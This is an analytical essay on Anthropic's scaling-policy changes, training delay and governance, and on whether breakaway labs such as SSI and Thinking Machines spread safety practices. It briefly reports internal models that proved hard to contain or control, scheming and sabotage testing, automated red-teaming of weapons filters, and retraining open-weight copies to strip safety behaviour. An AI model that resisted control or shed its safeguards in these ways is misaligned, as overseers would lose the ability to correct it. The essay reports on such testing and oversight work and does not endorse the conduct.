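Anthropic has kept its new promises so far. By April 2026 it had met two Roadmap goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records another met in October, almost three months early. For that goal, the company had to show that an automated system was at least as good at finding ways around its weapons filters as the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, spends more than 60 pages on the danger from models that pursue aims of their own, including a section in which Claude reviews the assessment.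 Anthropic chose these goals itself, but they took real work. The company also keeps editing the rules. It revised them four times in under five months, up to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July.

### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

The change in policy soon had practical consequences. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told American regulators in its share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. In a safety report dated the day before, it had concluded, though with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the threshold.

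Anthropic has since clarified the wording, but this is essentially the level that the old policy called AI R&D-5. Once a model reached it, Anthropic would have had to be able to resist state hackers or stop. Under version 3, it has to pursue its Roadmap goals and explain itself in a Risk Report. The old rule might not have applied yet, because it concerned actual models and Anthropic's finding was mostly about future ones. Even so, less than nine months after withdrawing its promise, the company was close to the point where the promise would have been difficult to keep. Karnofsky had predicted roughly this outcome, which his critics had feared.

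### Did other companies retreat too?

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause, and called the changes "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and several of its reviewers are prominent campaigners, so their grades are probably harsher than another panel's would be. But anyone can check that the pledges were weakened by comparing old and new versions of the policies.

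OpenAI's retreat came before version 3. In April 2025 it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

The clause closely resembles the exception that Anthropic had widened six months earlier, since a careless rival triggers both. OpenAI may have borrowed the idea from Anthropic, or equally from ARC Evals, which had recommended this kind of flexibility from the start and whose 2023 page OpenAI had praised. Either way, exceptions seem to have spread through the same few documents and small group of people as the thresholds did.

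Exceptions should spread more easily than safeguards, however. A company that copies a filter has to pay engineers to run it and apologise to the customers it annoys, while copying an exemption saves money and takes less justification. These clauses also interact, because a lab that lowers its safeguards gives every other lab grounds for lowering theirs. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards should help raise standards, but Karnofsky himself expects little from it, since companies can rarely see how well a rival's protections work.

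Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. The reviewers' finding doesn't show whether that happened, because it covers changes made both before and after version 3, and OpenAI's clause came ten months before version 3. Companies facing the same competitors and new laws also had similar reasons to choose looser wording.

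The companies sometimes did better than their written commitments. OpenAI slowed work on a model in August 2026 because of its hacking ability, and shelved another that failed its safety tests in October.

### Refusing the Pentagon

The same week it published version 3, Anthropic, which already had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, refused to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons for the Department of War. Pete Hegseth responded by announcing a "supply chain risk" label for the company, which could also frighten off other companies that sell to the military.

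The refusal is good evidence about Anthropic's culture because the managers who made it couldn't know how much it would hurt the company. They were defying a government that could damage Anthropic in several ways, and OpenAI was ready to take the business. Investors more than doubled Anthropic's valuation within three months, so either the refusal did less harm than it seemed likely to, or growth in other business offset the harm.

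The dispute was about how a customer could use a model that Anthropic was otherwise willing to supply. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, counts Anthropic among the companies that have moved towards military work. Anthropic's two limits did not slow its research or help a competitor build a better model. A company might well give up a large customer on principle and still refuse to fall behind its competitors, the sacrifice that the pause commitment was about.

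Anthropic has also limited the use of Claude Fable 5 for frontier AI development, and its motives for doing so are harder to judge. The limits may reduce its sales, but the customers with the most reason to object are companies trying to build competing models, so a firm with no interest in safety might want the same restriction.

### Amodei's calls to slow down

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had changed his mind about speed. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and that investing in safety was no longer enough. The industry, he wrote, had to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of its models so that safety work could catch up. He committed Anthropic to taking in embedded evaluators, outsiders who get much the same access as employees, whatever its competitors did, but left the slowdown itself to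 governments and the industry together.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a sceptical writer who follows the AI companies closely, read the prospectus a month later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concluded that, apart from the evaluators, Anthropic would not slow down unless everyone did. He also pointed out that its plan depended on using AI to improve AI, and that it told investors it would lose to its rivals if that failed.

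On 30 November the company went further than he had expected. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to give itself time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it had also stopped the general release of new advanced models.

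Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

Moving those people is the most convincing part, because it diverts effort from the research that keeps Anthropic competitive and is awkward to reverse. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to impose. Anthropic also chose the length of both delays and can end either one.

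Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the news. Karnofsky had expected a company that stopped alone to look deluded while its rivals raised money more easily, but investors reacted in the opposite way to this short delay. They might still react as he feared to a year-long pause, or to one that came with a warning that the company's own models were dangerous.

Amodei (2026) defends the record as a whole in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He accepts that being ahead speeds up the field as well as making it easier to raise rivals' safety standards, and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He still thinks a complete halt is neither possible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective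 Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic has never made clear what evidence would lead it to stop. Anthropic dropped the closest thing it had to such a rule in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the bargain itself in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. By Amodei's own account, Anthropic draws others into racing towards very powerful AI as well as towards better safety, and Mowshowitz thinks even the best current safety is far from good enough. He grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, but says that at other times it doesn't.

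### Staff who left and staff who doubt

Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned about two weeks before version 3 came out. In his letter he complained of pressure on the organisation but did not accuse it of breaking a particular commitment. His departure is therefore evidence of how one senior employee felt about Anthropic, but weak evidence about any specific decision.

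Jacob Coxon left the company more publicly. He resigned over AI safety, and Nolan reports that he spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. More than 100 people demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Many of these critics had once been the company's natural allies.

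Some current employees also have doubts. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

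Anthropic announced the delay six days later. The company may have decided on it well before the article, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it. But managers who know that many of their staff are frightened of a model have a strong reason to wait, even without a written policy. Because Anthropic tends to hire people who worry about AI, its staff may still restrain it now that the pause commitment is gone, as long as they stay and keep objecting.

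### What the Trust and the company's legal form can enforce

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a Delaware company type for businesses with a social purpose. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares, the company says its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

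This gives directors room to be cautious. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the form allows a board to pursue both profit and the public mission, so a director who votes to delay a profitable launch is legally protected. It does much less to make a reluctant board careful. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over how directors balance the two, so someone harmed by a model can't. In a listed company, the stockholders suing need shares worth about $2 million or more. Courts also generally accept a decision by directors who were informed and had no personal stake in it.

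Anthropic argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the main ways of holding directors to account all push them towards stockholders' financial interests. So it set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that four of the Trust's five seats are filled. The trustees are the head of a global health charity, who chairs the Trust, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this group looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety one.

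The Trust's strongest power is replacing directors, who can in turn replace the chief executive, but that is a slow way to deal with an imminent launch. Since it dropped the pause, Anthropic has added some more practical powers, though none amounts to a veto over an ordinary release. If the company's case for going ahead depends partly on rivals posing similar risks, the Trust and the board must both approve the Risk Report. Since April 2026, the Trust can also ask for an outside review of any Risk Report, approve the choice of reviewers and expect regular briefings.

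The Trust's majority on the board has also been weaker than it sounds. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the Trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats in early October, but one of the four was vacant, leaving three Trust-appointed directors and three others. The chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the two groups had disagreed. The agreement that governs the Trust isn't public, so outsiders can't read the terms on which shareholders might change or dissolve it.

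The share sale strengthened the founders further. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of directors the Trust doesn't choose, so public shareholders can't outvote it on those matters. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 days. The critical Effective Altruism Forum post complained of investors' influence over Anthropic's governance, and this arrangement largely removes that influence. Anthropic's mission is now well protected from shareholders who want faster profits, but little would stop the founders if they changed their minds about it.

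Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if they have the employees' support. Employees hold a special class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Sam Altman but still lost to his staff. Anthropic's trustees would likewise need the support of many employees to stop the founders from releasing a dangerous model.

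## Have later breakaway labs carried safety practices with them?

Anthropic's founders may have been unusual, so later breakaway labs are a useful check on whether departing researchers generally spread safety practices. Two of these labs make an especially good comparison because their founders, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, were both senior at OpenAI when it adopted its Preparedness Framework, and both had reportedly doubted Sam Altman's leadership. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, and Murati announced Thinking Machines Lab eight months later. SSI has published no research, while Thinking Machines Lab makes its models freely available.

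### Safe Superintelligence

The founders of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) promised to build a single product, a safe AI far more capable than people, and to sell nothing along the way. Their founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, described safety and capability as technical problems to solve together. They planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so that the company could "scale in peace". The statement didn't explain how to measure whether safety was ahead, and it named no capability thresholds, tests or conditions for stopping.

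The plan makes sense as a reaction to OpenAI. Sutskever co-led the Superalignment team there, which never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it. A company with no products has no launch dates, so it doesn't have to shorten safety tests to meet them.

By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether SSI still intended to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe." He still liked staying out of the market's "rat race", which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But superintelligence might take a long time to build, and he had come to think that the world needs to see powerful AI because people can't imagine it from descriptions. Patel also argued for early release on the grounds that planes now crash less often and Linux has fewer bugs mostly because people used them, noticed the failures and fixed them. Sutskever replied that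 he would have released a superintelligence gradually even under the original plan, but that he now put more weight on releasing AI in steps and in advance, which might change what the company did.

OpenAI and Anthropic justify their own releases with much the same argument, that releasing weaker models gives the public time to prepare. Within a year and a half, the founder who had moved furthest from OpenAI's way of working had partly returned to it.

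### Who pays for a lab with nothing to sell

SSI has no customers, but it has investors. The forecasting company FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) reports that SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation. By then, Nvidia and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had bought stakes, according to the single source behind Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

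Sutskever told Patel that SSI's money goes further than it seems to, because bigger companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and their researchers spend time on product features. Patel pointed out that OpenAI, by public estimates, was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that OpenAI had to divide that among many projects. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the answer would reveal itself.

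Market pressure still reached SSI in 2025, when Meta tried to buy the company while it was raising money. Sutskever refused, but his co-founder Daniel Gross, then the chief executive, "in some sense said yes", as Sutskever put it. Gross left for Meta that June, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. Sutskever stresses that Gross was the only person to go to Meta and that he gained a lot of ready cash by doing so. Since the other staff stayed, the episode is better evidence of what a rival will pay for a well-known founder than of SSI's culture.

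In July 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced a further investment in SSI and access to its next generation of computers, which will increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Nvidia did not publish the amount, but eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) puts it at $5 billion, which would bring the total to about $8 billion. A month later Gavin Baker, one of SSI's investors, indicated that the company was about to launch its first language model. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) added that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, but it named no one who had confirmed this.

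FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) reports that, as of 14 November 2026, SSI had released no model, product or paper in 29 months, and gives it a 5% chance of showing anything before the new year. Sutskever has therefore kept his promise to ignore the market's timetable, though investors have made this easy by continuing to fund him without seeing a product.

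### Why a secretive lab can hardly spread its practices

Anthropic's influence, as far as it had any, came through things that other people could see, such as its published policy and its interpretability team. SSI offers nothing similar. Competitors can't copy tests that SSI hasn't disclosed, and because it has no customers, they can't learn from it what safeguards cost a business. SSI's staff of about 50 could take its methods elsewhere, but hardly any of them are known to have left. SSI may be doing excellent safety work, but for now the rest of the industry doesn't benefit from it.

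SSI's secrecy is harder to fix because it may cover safety ideas as well as commercial details. Sutskever told Patel that he had ideas about why people learn so much more reliably than AI models do, but that circumstances made them hard to discuss. Later in the interview he suggested that alignment may be difficult for the same reason. Models learn human values in a fragile way, perhaps because they generalise poorly, meaning they fail to apply what they have learned to new situations. If he is right, the discovery that makes AI safer would also make it much more capable. Anthropic can describe its weapons filters without helping anyone build a better model than Claude, but SSI might not be able to share its best safety idea without giving away what its investors are paying for.

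Sutskever has shared only a few opinions. He would like the first superintelligent systems to care about all sentient life and the strongest ones to have some cap on their power, though he doesn't know how to impose it. He also predicted that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety once their systems began to feel powerful, and that their alignment strategies would converge. He saw the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models as an early sign of this.

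His prediction looks accurate a year later, now that the heads of rival labs have backed a slowdown and their companies are planning a joint standards body. But it implies that safety practices spread because everyone gets frightened at about the same time, and that one lab's example has little effect.

SSI's silence may at least put less pressure on competitors, because they have no SSI product to respond to. But rumours can still create pressure, and one about Anthropic's chatbot seems to have been enough to hurry OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT.

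### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati's company took the opposite approach. On its website, Thinking Machines Lab made three promises about safety:

- to keep a high safety bar, preventing misuse of its models while leaving users as much freedom as possible
- to share its best practices and recipes for building safe AI with the industry
- to speed up outside research on alignment by sharing code, datasets and model specs

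It also planned to publish papers and code often. Its founders thought that safety comes from combining research with careful real-world testing, and that they could learn about stronger models from methods for today's. Veeravalli reports that by July 2025 it had raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia and AMD also took part. Like Anthropic, it is a public benefit corporation.

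Thinking Machines Lab released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026) and a smaller version two weeks later. Anyone can download and modify the weights of both. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company is concentrating on models that customers can adapt instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks, but it is already training more powerful successors.

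Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company decided that Inkling was safe to release. Its staff tested what the model knew about weapons and hacking and whether it could use that knowledge. They also tried harmful requests in 17 languages, paired with harmless ones that looked similar. Four outside organisations then tested the model before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for bad responses to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.

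Anyone who has an open model's weights can train out its safety behavior, so for the last test the staff retrained copies of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and measured how dangerous the results were. The copies gave no more help with weapons or hacking than open models that people could already download.

This is a serious effort for a first model, but the standard behind it is weaker than it looks. The company asked only whether Inkling would add much to the risk from existing open models, which is a reasonable question about a model well behind the frontier. But if every open developer asks the same question, each release raises the baseline for the next, and the total risk can grow a lot through releases that each seem to add little and can't be recalled once the weights are public.

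Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier. It has not yet decided what evidence would justify wider access or what would make it stop, but it has promised a more detailed framework covering both. Until it publishes one, it has a good account of how it tested two models but no safety framework of the kind that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have.

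Its record on the three promises is mixed. It admits that an open model's refusals are not a lasting safeguard, so it is hard to see how the company can prevent misuse once it has released the weights. It has done better at sharing methods, and it plans grants for outside safety researchers who use Tinker, its service for customising models. But Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he expected from American labs, and found almost nothing of interest in the document on training data.

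### Who learned from whom

Thinking Machines is unusually open about whose safety work it draws on. It credits OpenAI for the method behind its retraining test, and Anthropic, the non-profit EleutherAI and the British government's AI institute for research on removing dangerous material from training data. It also wants to release stronger models in stages, starting with people who defend computer systems, citing Anthropic's early release of Mythos to a small group of trusted organisations as the precedent.

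This is some of the clearest evidence that one breakaway lab has influenced another. But OpenAI and Anthropic published this work after Murati and her co-founders had left OpenAI, so the people at Thinking Machines seem to have learned these methods by reading about them, rather than bringing them from their old company.

One exception may be the company's model spec, which testers at Scale AI used to judge Inkling's answers. Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer when it published its first Model Spec, and her team probably brought the practice with them.

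Staff who return to their old lab can also bring practices back. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two of Murati's co-founders, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Neither had been a safety specialist. Zoph had worked on the later stages of training, and Metz on large-scale training and evaluation, so anything they brought back was more likely to concern how to build models.

Inkling is also too recent for rivals to have copied much from it. If they do copy something, it would most likely be the retraining test, since every company that releases open weights faces the same problem. The credit for that test would belong largely to OpenAI, though.

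### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

For the other breakaway labs, the fullest evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which has 37 indicators in six domains. Some are concrete, such as whether a company pays people who find security holes in its models, or runs trials to see how much a model helps someone do harm. Others require more judgement, such as the quality of a company's plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people. The index draws on public documents, press reports, other organisations' test results and a 35-question survey.

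The outside reviewers then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. They held large and small companies to the same absolute standards and could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. The table shows the grades for the three breakaway labs among the nine companies and for three established developers.

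| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D- |
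| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F | F |
| Score (an A is 4.0) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Among all nine companies, xAI came seventh and Mistral last. The Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek came fifth, sixth and eighth.

The institute graded neither SSI nor Thinking Machines. It chose companies mainly by how well their models ranked in April on Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, and by whether they were still investing in frontier models. Neither lab had released a model of its own by then. A company that shows the public nothing, as SSI has, can avoid a bad grade.

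The grades depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The five companies that returned the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) all ranked above the four that didn't. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but returning the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, and the answers gave reviewers more to praise. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume that official reports are true.

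Some indicators also reflect the institute's own campaigns. One gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement organised by the institute, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The institute has connections with founders and backers of more than one of these labs. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, helped to found the institute, and Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015.

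The letter grades also exaggerate some differences. A D- starts at 0.7, so xAI failed by 0.05, and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. But Anthropic's score is four times xAI's and eight times Mistral's, and weighting a few indicators differently would be unlikely to reverse that order.

The institute admits that its focus on observable practices may undervalue "safety culture", which it considers crucial but hard to measure. The Index therefore has the same weakness as Stelling and colleagues' scores.

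### xAI and Mistral

Elon Musk personally supported SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. But the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that his company, xAI, had a meaningful safety team or was seriously engaging with the risk of losing control of AI. Its reviewers noted a gap between what Musk says and what xAI does, including the company's near silence on most policy questions.

xAI does have a safety framework, and one reviewer found some of its thresholds and its analysis of threats useful. But it gives no person or committee clear authority to act when a model reaches a threshold, so the reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI had also published no data on whether its models can do AI research. It releases some of its system prompts but no description of how its models should behave. It had answered the institute's survey for every earlier edition, and this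 time it didn't.

xAI's worst grade outside governance and existential safety was for current harms. Reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to generate sexual images of children on a large scale and to digitally undress people in photographs, including minors. Blocking such requests is among the most basic safety practices, whatever a company believes about superintelligence. OpenAI and Google had worked on filters for this long before xAI existed, and xAI's team, which came largely from those companies, must have known about them.

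Mistral's founders promised little on safety, so they have broken fewer promises. Their company still has no safety framework, despite the Seoul commitments. The reviewers say its leaders consistently play down the dangers of frontier AI and at times dismiss them. Its models did badly on the safety benchmarks. The company presents its sales of AI for defence as a matter of European sovereignty, and it disclaims responsibility for how customers deploy the technology.

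Mistral could fairly object that the Index holds it to the same expectations as the leading labs, even though its models are weaker and so probably less dangerous. Thinking Machines used a version of this argument for Inkling, but it also ran the tests and published a summary of the results, while Mistral has mostly asked people to take the point on trust.

Arthur Mensch also left DeepMind a year before it published its safety framework, so he could have taken DeepMind's habits with him but not a written policy. Sutskever and Murati both left a company that already had one.

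The institute lists recent progress for six of the nine companies but none for xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek. Rivals would find few safeguards to borrow at either of the two breakaway labs. xAI's framework could even weaken safety practices elsewhere, because it shows other companies that they can publish a framework without giving anyone the power to enforce it.

### The newer billion-dollar labs

Investors have since funded many more breakaway labs. FutureSearch tracks six "neolabs", its term for billion-dollar start-ups whose founders left the big labs. It considers SSI the most likely of them to challenge the frontier labs.

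None of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues compared in 2025 came from a company founded after 2023. Some of the newer labs were only months old then, and a lab that has not trained a strong model has little to put in a framework. But these companies are raising enough money to train strong models quickly, and the law may not require frameworks from them when they do. California's SB 53 requires a published framework only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it does not cover a lab that sells nothing, such as SSI, however powerful its models become.

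This gap could matter in practice, because FutureSearch expects SSI to build a frontier-class model around April 2031 without showing the public anything before then. Nobody can forecast a secretive company five years ahead with much precision, but the incentives make this scenario unsurprising. SSI's founders promised to avoid products, the law bases its duties on revenue, and the best-known safety ranking covers only companies with highly ranked models.

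### What the founders brought with them

Damon Phillips found that lawyers who started firms tended to reproduce the habits of the firms they had left. If the founders of AI labs with roots in OpenAI had mainly carried over its practices, their labs should be much more alike than they are. Anthropic published the first safety framework and leads the rankings. SSI says almost nothing about its work, Thinking Machines releases its weights along with its test results, and xAI, whose founder helped to start OpenAI, gets a failing grade.

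The founders' beliefs don't predict the results well either. Sutskever and Musk have both warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI, but outsiders can't assess Sutskever's lab, and reviewers rate Musk's very poorly. Murati, who left mainly to pursue her own projects, has told the public more about how her company tests its models than either of them has. Publishing the weights made this disclosure almost unavoidable, since thousands of strangers could examine the model within hours and would want to know why the company thought it was safe. A lab's practices seem to depend at least as much on how it makes money and whom it answers to as on what its founders learned at their last job.

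Five companies are too few to settle the question, and two of them are young. Anthropic was about two and a half years old when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. SSI is now almost that old and Thinking Machines is not yet two, so neither is late by that standard. But Anthropic had no earlier policy to copy, while Sutskever and Murati can start from a dozen published frameworks and METR's free example drafts, and both worked at a company that had a framework. If either wanted a framework, a few people could write a decent first version within months.
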